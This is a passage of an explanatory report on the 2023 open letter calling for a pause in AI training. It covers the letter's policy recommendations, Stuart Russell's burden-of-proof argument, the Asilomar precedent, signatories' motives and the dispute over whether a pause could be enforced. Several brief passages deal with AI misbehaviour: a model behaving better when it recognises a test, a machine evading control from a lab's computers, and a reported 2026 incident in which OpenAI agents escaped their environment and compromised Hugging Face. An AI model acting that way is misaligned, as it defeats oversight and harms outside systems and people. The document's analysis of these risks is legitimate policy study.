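5. AI models should carry watermarks, so that developers can identify who leaked them. Meta's model LLaMA had leaked in March 2023, and Meta still did not know who was responsible.
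6. Governments should spend much more on technical safety research. FLI cited an estimate of only about 100 full-time researchers in the field worldwide, compared with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022.
7. Governments should fund standards for identifying AI-generated content, require companies to disclose when a person is talking to a chatbot, and oblige them to build systems that put the user's interests first.

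Most of these measures would be useful with or without a pause. A government could pass a liability law or a chatbot disclosure rule while laboratories continued training, and either would apply to products already on sale. The rules on certification and computing power are closer to the letter's purpose, because they would stop a developer from releasing or training a powerful system until it had done some safety work. The seven recommendations omit the letter's call for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

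### Russell's case for making the developer prove safety

Russell described the purpose of the pause similarly but put more emphasis on the burden of proof. He told the World Economic Forum that companies had developed a powerful technology without regulation, and that governments move slowly, so a pause would let regulation "catch up". He said in a 7 April interview, Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), that the "real reason" for the moratorium was that developers should take sensible precautions before deploying a system that will affect millions or even billions of people.

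Russell's rule places the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a product is acceptably safe before it goes on the market. Ordinary liability law usually lets a company sell a product first and pay damages if it turns out to be harmful. Russell compared his rule to speed limits, which let the police fine a driver without waiting for a death and a lawsuit. When companies replied that it was very hard to stop LLMs from misbehaving, he called the excuse lame, since nobody would accept it from the operator of a nuclear power plant that kept exploding.

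The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous something is, as was the case with LLMs. A company can release a model when nobody understands how it works if critics have to prove it dangerous, but not if the company has to prove it safe first.

Russell wanted to apply this rule to computers as well. An ordinary computer runs any program unless antivirus software recognises it as dangerous. He told CNN that hardware and operating systems should instead run only programs known to be safe. He argued in the Science Friday interview that this was feasible because only a handful of companies make the hardware, and they had already cooperated worldwide on technology to protect copyright.

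Russell also said that the OECD principles require developers to show that a system presents no undue risk before they deploy it, so all the major governments had "arguably" already supported the letter's request. But the passage that FLI quoted requires only that systems be reasonably safe, and does not specify who must demonstrate this, to whom or when. Russell told CNN a few weeks later that principles "have no teeth until they're turned into regulation". The OECD wording supports his goal, but he needed a further argument for requiring developers to prove safety before deployment.

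### A halt to training or a bar on release

In his *Guardian* article of 2 April, Russell proposed that developers hold back a powerful system until they could show it was safe. This differed from what the letter he had signed proposed.

| | Pause letter | Russell's article |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Release of powerful systems without evidence that they are safe |
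| How long it lasts | At least six months | Until the developer has shown that the system is safe |
| What may continue | Sale of existing systems and other AI research | Training inside the laboratory |

Banning the release of a new model would protect the public from its misuse, but the developer could still train and run it in private. Russell considers this a serious gap, because a machine capable of evading control might do so from the laboratory's own computers. A halt to training closes the gap only temporarily. If laboratories resumed after six months without adequate protocols, the next model would not have to pass any test.

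Russell did not always keep the two requests apart. He described the letter to the World Economic Forum as asking for a pause on both the "development and release" of stronger models. FLI's policy brief described the pause as lasting until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas the letter had set only a minimum length. The words "at least" in the letter allow this reading, but it greatly changes what a laboratory would be agreeing to. A laboratory that promised a six-month pause could keep its word and resume training in October 2023, while one that promised to wait for the protocols might never resume.

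Russell told CNN that, because nobody knows how LLMs work, there is no way to show that they and their descendants are safe. If he was right, requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release would keep every stronger LLM off the market until researchers learned to understand such models or built something else. He seems to have accepted this, since he told the World Economic Forum that if a company cannot get its system to follow the rules, it can't release the system.

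Russell had more modest expectations for the letter itself. He wrote in *The Guardian* that he had signed hoping it would "at least" lead to a serious conversation about safeguards among policymakers, companies and researchers. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of the article, he also argued that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks. Since that conversation could happen without anyone stopping training, Russell may have thought the letter worth signing even if no laboratory complied, though he did want them to comply.

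### What six months could have delivered

In its published answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The policy brief contains a similar admission, but argues that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. This argument is reasonable, because auditors can write better tests for a model they can examine than for a successor that does not exist yet, and regulators who started with GPT-4 would not find their rules out of date on the day they took effect. However, products built on GPT-4 would still have changed during the pause, and FLI would have needed a way to decide which training runs counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". It suggested a limit on training compute.

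Lawmaking and research tend to take much longer than six months. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the law was still a draft when FLI published its brief two years later. In a *New York Times* article, Russell (2019) wrote that the research needed to build machines that are uncertain about human preferences, as he proposed, "could take a decade to complete", and that regulators would then have to make companies adopt the safe designs. In May 2023 he told CNN that this work had gone quite slowly and that, by some estimates, fewer than 100 people in the world were doing it.

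Laboratories did not pause, but work published in the six months after the letter gives some idea of what a pause could have produced. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt to spell out safety standards for the most capable models. In August, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), a group that included two Microsoft employees, proposed extending standards, licences and liability to the whole world. Both were researchers' proposals, and a regulator would have needed much more time to turn them into tests and rules. With the laboratories' full attention, such groups might have produced a first set of shared tests by September. There is no sign that they could have found a way to show that a stronger LLM was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, since nobody knew how to do that for GPT-4.

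So six months was much better suited to the conversation Russell hoped for than to meeting the safety standard in the letter. FLI could defend six months as a minimum that laboratories might agree to, but anyone who took the standard seriously should have expected to ask for an extension.

### The precedent of Asilomar

FLI and Russell both cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists can stop in time. The conference was about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford had made such a molecule in 1972, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of the meeting as a model for reducing other risks. Some scientists feared that the technique could turn harmless microbes into dangerous ones.

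*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written by two organisers of the Asilomar conference, describes how a group of American scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments in July 1974, partly to allow time for a conference. Many colleagues were dismayed, but all of them observed it. About eight months later, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and agreed that research should proceed under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that initially ruled out some lines of research and required rigorous containment for others. The authorities relaxed them as knowledge improved, and twenty years later most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

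The biologists' pause was close to what FLI had in mind. People who understood the technology called for the halt, limited it to the experiments that worried them, and used the time to agree on conditions for going ahead. The field then flourished, which counts against the idea that a pause must cripple research. But the biologists took eight months to hold a meeting and about two years to get official guidelines, even though their community was much smaller and more cooperative than the AI field.

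They also had a funder with power over nearly everyone involved. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. In 2023 private companies were paying for the largest AI models, and no public body could stop them by cutting off a grant. Russell was aware of the problem and liked to repeat a lesson from a 2008 retrospective by Berg, which he paraphrased as saying that once commercial interests dominate the conversation, it is too late to regulate. He meant this as a warning to act quickly. But FLI's letter describes laboratories already locked in an "out-of-control race", and if that was accurate, Berg's lesson suggests that it was already too late for an Asilomar.

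The biologists also knew what precautions to ask for. They could require physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, and biological containment, such as microbes too weak to survive outside the lab. AI labs in 2023 had no comparable way to contain a powerful LLM, so a conference on AI would have had to call for research into containment methods before it could prescribe any.

Asilomar fits Russell's wider aims less well. He told the World Economic Forum that the biologists of the 1970s had also decided against heritable changes to the human genome. But Berg and Singer recalled that the Asilomar organisers deliberately kept the ethical and legal questions about genetic engineering off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were still speculative. That probably made agreement easier. FLI's letter, by contrast, raises propaganda, job losses and the loss of control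 over civilisation in a single paragraph. Berg and Singer also considered it a success that scientists had avoided restrictive legislation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that the conference's real legacy is letting scientists govern themselves. Russell wanted enforceable rules for companies, so Asilomar is a better precedent for the pause than for the rules he hoped would follow it.

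The fears about recombinant DNA proved largely unfounded. Berg and Singer reported that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Berg later told the magazine *Distillations* that the halt had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again. Sceptics of the pause letter can call Asilomar a false alarm, while supporters can answer that delaying some experiments for less than a year was a small loss when nobody knew the risk. We can't infer the danger of stronger LLMs from this outcome, but it is a good argument for rules that the authorities can loosen as evidence comes in. The pause letter has no provision for loosening its protocols if the fears prove exaggerated.

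### Aircraft, nuclear power and medicines

Governments restrict the sale or operation of aircraft, reactors and medicines, Russell's other main examples, but leave engineers and chemists largely free to work on new ones. Regulation in these fields did not begin with a general halt to research, so the examples support barring the release of AI systems better than they support halting training.

He used aviation as an example of how regulation creates trust, telling the World Economic Forum that people get on aeroplanes because strict rules govern aircraft design and pilot training. He expected most countries to set up AI agencies similar to the US Federal Aviation Administration. He saw no need to cap how intelligent machines could become, since aircraft can fly as fast as their makers like if they are safe. The comparison is weaker on how an agency would judge safety. Aeronautical engineers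 can calculate the load at which a wing will break and check the answer on a test rig. An AI agency set up in 2023 would have had the legal power to refuse a licence, but it would have had no comparable theory of how an LLM fails.

Russell used nuclear power to illustrate his older point that regulation can be in an industry's own interest. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, he said, the number of new plants commissioned each year fell about tenfold. He concluded that the way to destroy an industry is to leave it unregulated until it has a massive disaster. Yet in the same interview he said that nuclear power had been regulated from the beginning and that almost all of the industry's effort went into safety. He blamed the accident on cut corners in the reactor's design. Chernobyl is good evidence that one accident can ruin an industry, but it also shows that regulation may fail to prevent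 the accident. Russell's better argument was that people could not learn from losing control over AI as they did from Chernobyl, because they would not get it back.

Medicines best illustrate the burden of proof. A drug company may study a compound for years, but it cannot sell the drug until it has convinced a regulator with trial evidence. Russell pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration already had very strict requirements for AI tools that help doctors diagnose patients, and that the vast majority of systems failed to meet them.

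Drug approval also raises a difficulty for Russell. Regulators sometimes approve a drug even though nobody fully understands how it works, because the trials are convincing enough. If that is acceptable, it may also be possible to show that an LLM is safe without understanding its inner workings. Russell would need to explain why tests are less informative about an LLM than about a drug, and there are some good reasons. Trials test a drug for a few specific uses, whereas people give an LLM almost any task they can put into words. Many users also search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Unlike a drug, a capable enough model may even recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

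## Why other researchers signed, and what they expected

Many other early signatories shared Russell's alarm that nobody understood how GPT-4 worked, but few of those who explained their reasons were mainly worried about losing control of a future machine. The best evidence about them comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), in which two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories why they had signed, what troubled them about AI and what they wanted to happen next.

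The students sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. They read and approved what the paper said about them, so the quotations are probably fair.

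The sample is a weaker guide to signatories in general. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and admitted that the sample was exceptionally small and biased. About three quarters of their emails led to no contribution, and signatories with reservations may have been more willing to explain their views than those who fully agreed with the letter. The 37 people in the sample are also a tiny fraction of the list, which had 27,565 names in the copy that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000, which may include names that FLI had not yet checked.

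Timing could have affected the answers too. Most of the interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May 2023, when the letter was already famous and the laboratories had not paused. Some people may have remembered expecting less from the pause, and more from the publicity, than they had in March.

### Little hope of a pause

Almost none of the contributors signed with much hope that laboratories would stop for six months, and nobody the students spoke to was confident that it would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory really expected a pause. Some did want one, including Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, who thought it would be wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

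Hindsight probably does not explain all of this. Soon after the letter came out, Murray (2023) reported that Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, had signed on the first day while doubting that anyone could implement a real pause.

Several contributors also disagreed with the text itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

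Vardi signed anyway because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders, including some from industry, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He took no position on whether doomsday was coming, and said people had to deal with the "clear and present danger" first. He meant things like algorithms that maximised profit by showing different people different realities, phishing emails that fewer and fewer people could recognise, and automation that was about to reach white-collar jobs.

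### Whom the signatories wanted to reach

Struckman and Kupiec found that the signatories hoped to influence developers, regulators and the public. That would give them a reason to ask for a pause even if they did not expect one.

Some thought the letter could help developers who already wanted to be careful. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said that the companies did not want to destroy the world but were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust their rivals to do the same. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A manager who wanted another month of testing, for example, could point to it when investors asked why a competitor had released its model first. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down, but he conceded that it was impossible to know. Perilli thought the idea naive, because people with a once-in-a-lifetime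 chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not let a group of researchers or ethicists stop them.

Some researchers inside the laboratories also favored caution. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists who gave DeepMind as their employer: Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who had also co-founded FLI. A pause would probably have affected DeepMind, among other laboratories.

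Other signatories focused more on what governments would do. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, expected little from governments, which he thought understood technology mainly as a source of tax revenue. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, was more hopeful about the US government, though he thought it would probably regulate badly.

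Signers who agreed on little else hoped the letter would reach the public. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, a software researcher whose main worry was human extinction, would have done a lot to convince one more person to take the risks seriously.

Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded. He said this in September, when it was clear that the laboratories had not paused, so he may have hoped for more in March. Still, Russell's modest hope for a serious conversation about safeguards was typical of the people who signed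 with him.

### The dangers they had in mind

Nearly all the contributors worried that developers could not explain how their models worked. Struckman and Kupiec used Bubeck's reply to Russell, "We have no idea", to sum up this fear, which lay behind most of the contributors' other fears. Contributors differed over what this ignorance might lead to.

Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, came closest to Russell's theory. He told the students that people may ask a reinforcement learning system for something other than what they really want, and that they cannot know beforehand how the system will best satisfy the objective they specified. This is Russell's King Midas problem. Barto had discussed it in his own textbook, and he credited the point to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded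 cybernetics. So at least one signatory had reached the first half of Russell's argument while working in a field that builds machines on the standard model.

Barto's remedies were more conventional than Russell's. In the parts of the interview that Struckman and Kupiec reported, he did not propose making machines uncertain about human preferences, but complained that AI developers ignored ordinary engineering practice. A civil engineer with a new way to build bridges, he said, would not just put one up and let the public try it. He recalled being excited when early reinforcement learning systems did something unexpected, but those systems stayed in the laboratory. Winfield made the same complaint more bluntly, calling the whole approach "bad engineering" and asking people to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things.

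Most interviewees also mentioned job losses. Others worried about political propaganda, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, military use, the treatment of low-paid workers who label training data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Members of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, gave similar reasons for signing. They said the systems were open to too many kinds of abuse and that nobody reviewed them before release. On the day the letter became public, Alabama Public Radio's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that some signatories were not worried about "superhuman" AI. The charge that signatories ignored present harms is therefore unfair to many of them.

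But a pause in training would have done little about most present harms, as with the misuse that Russell feared. The contributors' own proposals reflect this, and they ranged from letting companies carry on to stopping altogether:

| Signatory | What should happen to large AI models |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Perilli | Companies should carry on, but outsiders should be able to examine the training data and methods |
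| Benjamin Rosman, University of the Witwatersrand | The public should not have access to the largest models, and there might be size limits for models trained on certain subjects |
| Andrew Barto | Governments should regulate industry strictly but leave research alone |
| Phillip Isola | Development would ideally take place only in research, though it is hard to separate from commercial work |
| Moshe Vardi | Governments might control advanced systems as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons |
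| James Koppel | Nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 |

Only Koppel's position clearly requires the pause the letter asked for, and he wanted it to last much longer than six months. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to go ahead. Barto's position does not fit the letter well, because a halt to training would also have stopped research on stronger models.

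### The signatories with ties to CHAI

Gillian Hadfield gave the clearest explanation of any of Russell's colleagues who signed, and her reasons differed from his. Her connection to CHAI is also the least certain among them. In a Canadian television debate, which the Rotman School of Management later published in condensed form, she said she had signed "so that we would have these very conversations". She did not think it essential to stop progress or believe that humanity was on a precipice.

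Hadfield also rejected Russell's central scenario, a "rogue AI" that develops its own goals and sets out to kill people, as the main risk. She worried about what large numbers of autonomous programs might do to financial, economic and social systems, since such programs were already trading on markets and screening job applicants. A market could fail because many programs reacted badly to one another, even if each did what its owner had asked.

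Hadfield also objected to private laboratories deciding how to train their models, when to release them and what limits to impose. She thought the public should make those choices democratically, with advice from more than just engineers. She pointed out that the rules for cars had taken about 50 years to build up, and argued that AI was changing whole markets too fast for governments to wait that long.

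Hadfield's first step would have been a national register of large AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, what models they had and how they had trained them, much as companies register an address and a responsible person. If a training method later turned out to be dangerous, officials would know who was using it. She developed the proposal with two co-authors in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023), which argued that governments should begin by gathering basic information about the models. A register would not require anyone to stop training, which fits her statement that she had not signed the letter in order to stop progress.

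Bart Selman and Michael Wellman do not appear to have explained publicly why they signed, and their other statements about AI risk are only a rough guide to their reasons. In *Bart Selman*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile, Selman wrote that nobody can fully understand the future path of AI, so researchers should devote resources to guarding against possible existential risks. This is an argument for research, though it is compatible with wanting a pause.

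The closest thing to an explanation from Wellman is his September 2023 testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. The University of Michigan's *Senate testimony* (2023) summarised his warning that financial regulation was failing to keep up with algorithms that could make high-stakes trades with little or no human oversight. This resembles Hadfield's worry about markets, but may only reflect the banking committee's interest in finance. Wellman was also concerned about graver risks. The Center for AI Safety lists both him and Selman as signatories of its May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

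It is even harder to learn anything from a missing name, because FLI's list records only who signed. A CHAI researcher who is not on it may have objected to the text, may not have been invited to sign, or may not have wanted to sign any open letter.

### The AI presidents' alternative

In April 2023, the president-elect and eighteen current and former presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a letter offering what they called a "balanced perspective" on managing progress in AI. Researchers who wanted to express concern without asking for a pause could sign this letter instead.

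They began with benefits, such as cancer screening and the discovery of protein structures. They then acknowledged that AI systems could make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, empower bad actors and affect jobs, but they did not mention losing control of AI. They wanted governments to pay for scientists to study large models, encourage risk assessment and regulate applications. They asked companies to be open about their technology and let university researchers use their models. AAAI itself was to expand its work on safety and ethics, and none of these proposals required anyone to stop training models.

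Selman, AAAI's president from 2020 to 2022, signed both letters. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, president from 2005 to 2007, appears to have signed both too. Another former president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, knew GPT-4 closely and co-wrote the "Sparks" paper that had shocked Russell, but he did not join the call for a pause.

A person could consistently sign both letters, since one can want more safety research and also more time to do it. But the AAAI presidents wrote that researchers were "hard at work" on AI's shortcomings, while FLI wrote that the necessary planning and management were not happening. Selman's two signatures are easier to understand if he agreed with the general direction of each letter than if he endorsed every sentence.

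### Bengio's reasons

Yoshua Bengio, whose name came first on FLI's list, worked outside Russell's group and published his reasons soon after signing. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. AI progress had since accelerated unexpectedly, and machines could now pass for human in conversation, which is roughly what the Turing test requires.

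Bengio later described the change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had been glad that other people studied AI safety but had carried on with his own research. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, and it took him another month or two to be impressed. Russell already had a theory of how AI might go wrong and needed only to be persuaded that LLMs might matter. The two men began with different views but made the same request, which suggests that the alarm in early 2023 did not depend on CHAI's theory.

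They also emphasised different dangers. Bengio wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He thought it much more likely that people would do harm with GPT-4 and its successors, either deliberately or because they did not understand the consequences. He feared political disinformation, and he feared that a few people, companies or countries would gain enough power to endanger democracy, global security and competitive markets.

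Bengio mentioned AI systems that cause harm despite their programmers' objectives, but considered such longer-term risks harder to predict. He distanced himself from longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future, and argued for weighing every risk by its size and estimated probability. Under that rule, a small chance of permanently losing control could still outweigh many harms that were more likely. He and Russell therefore seem to have disagreed in 2023 more about how likely and how near that loss was than about how to weigh it.

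Bengio was hardly more hopeful about a pause than the people the MIT students interviewed. Asked whether the letter would convince the technology giants to slow down, he said it was worth starting a discussion "even if the hope is slim". He added that ChatGPT had given the less cautious companies an advantage, and he suspected that many people in the industry would welcome rules that applied to everyone. This is a better argument than Reiner's idea of cover, because a rule would also restrain the rivals a cautious company fears.

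### What a signature can reveal

The FLI letter described the AI race, warned of several dangers, called for a pause and set out a programme for governments. Signatories had to sign the whole text or none of it. Rosman told the MIT students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up".

A signature is good evidence that someone expected the letter to do more good than harm. It is probably also evidence that they thought AI development was going too fast, since every signatory in the MIT study agreed on that. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted a pause, especially if they did not expect one. Suppose a researcher thinks a pause would do 10 units of harm and publicity for the risks would do 2 units of good. If they think the letter has a 50% chance of causing a pause, the expected harm is 5 units and signing is a mistake. At 1%, the expected harm is only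 0.1 units, so signing for the publicity makes sense. Perilli may have reasoned somewhat like this. He signed a request for laboratories to stop training stronger models, but he expected no pause and told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

Signing a letter for publicity works best when readers assume the signatories agree with it. Struckman and Kupiec thought the experts' signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. But a reader who saw Vardi's name below a warning about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity could not have guessed how much of the text he rejected. The letter probably attracted more attention because its signatories seemed to agree more than they did.

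The same thing has happened with later appeals. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signatories of a new letter about slowing AI development "don't want a pause". Finding out how many AI researchers wanted a pause in 2023 would have required asking a random sample of them, including those who never signed anything.

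## The objection that a pause could not be enforced

Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng both doubted that anyone could carry out the pause, and neither supported the letter, though they disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks machines may well try to take control from people. Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, considers this implausible for decades and perhaps centuries.

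This objection combines several claims:

- A company will not stop training while its rivals carry on.
- Other countries, above all China, will not stop.
- Nobody can define or check "more powerful than GPT-4".
- A temporary stop only delays stronger systems and then releases them in a jump.

A good answer to one of these claims may not answer another. For example, a law could restrain every AI company in the United States but have no effect on China.

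### Companies with rivals

On 7 April 2023, Ng and LeCun held an online discussion titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said that asking laboratories to slow down did not seem "practical or implementable" while they were competing to create so much value. Ng (2023) later called a pause unworkable without government intervention in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, and said that such intervention would do even more harm to competition and innovation.

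Hinton explained his refusal to sign in a talk in Toronto early in 2024. In IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, he argued that there was too much economic gain from going fast. His evidence was OpenAI, whose board had a duty to put the company's mission before profit. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In Hinton's view, the arrangement was slanted entirely towards safety, yet "profits still won".

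LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman thought it foolish to expect everyone to stop because of a letter (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as 'foolish'*). Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI and had co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot company that had just raised $1.3 billion, so a pause could have cost him money. His claim that larger models are safer should therefore be treated with caution, but his prediction about the letter was correct. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a former AAAI president, had no such stake. He wrote on Twitter that the letter's policy proposals were ineffective or missing.

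The Future of Life Institute (FLI) agreed that companies were under competitive pressure, but thought they would privately welcome a pause. If all of them made a public commitment, the pressure would ease. Whether this would work depends on what a company thinks it would gain by training alone. Suppose it scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
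| Company trains, and values being ahead | 4 | 1 |
| Company trains, and fears what it might build | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 3p. For a company that fears what it might build, training is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so it should pause if p is above one half. A public and verifiable commitment from the rival could be enough to reassure it. For a company that values being ahead, training is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is 1 more than pausing however trustworthy the rival is. No promise from the rival will persuade this company to pause, but a fine of more than 1 for training would.

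FLI argued that nobody "wins" by developing systems that may be uncontrollable. That argument fits a company that fears such systems, but Hinton and Ng described an industry that values being ahead. Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised the letter, came close to their view that September, when he told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

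Russell also thought companies would stop only if governments intervened, and Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4 at Microsoft, had said the same. The letter proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. To show that a pause was impossible, Ng therefore had to show that governments could not impose one. Instead, he said that a government pause would be "terrible innovation policy", which is an objection to the harm it would do.

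Ng gave a good reason to think governments could enforce a pause. He argued that the comparison with Asilomar fails because nobody can recall an escaped pathogen, whereas governments can pass laws that make companies shut down their servers relatively quickly. A government with that power could also stop a training run.

LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research and development alone, because research produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. But he said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 had become product development, and he was less sure whether governments should be able to stop that. His distinction therefore protects GPT-4's successor much less than it first seems to.

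Some critics of the letter thought it was impossible to regulate anything. Russell told the World Economic Forum that governments felt powerless because tech companies had told them for decades that regulation kills innovation. His examples of regulated industries, such as aviation and medicine, show that a government can control companies on its own territory, but not that it could do so within a few months. In 2023 the United States had no law designed to stop a training run.

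Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, asked why the signatories had not used existing institutions. In comments that VentureBeat reported, she pointed to the European Union's AI Act, UNESCO and the Internet Governance Forum. Her point about the AI Act is strong, since it was well on its way to becoming binding law. UNESCO and the forum can only recommend that companies pause.

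According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals. It did so only after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### The China argument

In April 2023, Bill Gates asked who could stop and whether every country would agree to. He told Reuters that asking "one particular group" to pause would not solve the problem (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). The following month he opposed a pause because of what "bad guys" could do with the technology (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*). Hinton told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't", and told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023). He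 still considered AI an existential risk close enough to need a great deal of work immediately. According to MIT Sloan, he thought that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it.

FLI replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is a reasonable defence of a six-month pause, but it works poorly for a pause that lasts until laboratories can prove their models safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which might give competitors years to catch up.

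Russell complained on the World Economic Forum's podcast that people say "but China" as if it wins every argument. He thought it illogical to do something bad because China was going to do it. Whether he was right depends on whether people can control a sufficiently capable machine. If they can't, an American machine offers no protection against a Chinese one, and building both only increases the chance of a disaster, so the prospect of China going ahead is a reason to seek an agreement. If they can, a rival could use the machine to gain a military or economic advantage, and a country that stops alone may lose a great deal. Russell worried mainly about losing control, while Gates worried about who would hold the technology.

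Russell also pointed out that, shortly after the letter, China announced rules for AI systems that generate text and images. He said the rules were much stricter than anything the United States was likely to produce. They required systems to output true information. LLMs produce plausible text and cannot guarantee that it is true, so some people interpreted the rules as a ban on LLMs. Russell did not know whether the letter had influenced China.

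The rules Russell described were a draft from April 2023. The final version, which China's internet regulator issued in July, only required companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted systems that companies were developing but not offering to the Chinese public. At the end of August, the search company Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone. Russell's example is therefore good evidence against the claim that China would never restrict its AI companies, but weak evidence that China would have joined a pause, because the rules restricted the release of AI systems but not their training.

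### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

Altman's main criticism, which he made at MIT in April 2023, was that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of its thrust and said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it.

The letter's proposed pause on training would not have affected any stronger model that a laboratory had already finished training and kept private. Altman said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, but nobody outside the company could easily verify this.

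FLI's suggested measure, training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For an LLM, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the network, given the correct answer, takes about four more per parameter.

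Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, having trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI has not published these figures for GPT-4, so the comparison relies on an outside estimate.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
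| GPT-4 (2023) | Not published | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a lot of computation. A limit set at GPT-4's estimated training compute would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B but allowed DeepSeek-V3. Both scored between 87% and 89% on a multiple-choice test where GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. One test is a crude measure of capability, but DeepSeek's result shows that a developer can build a capable model while staying well below a compute limit.

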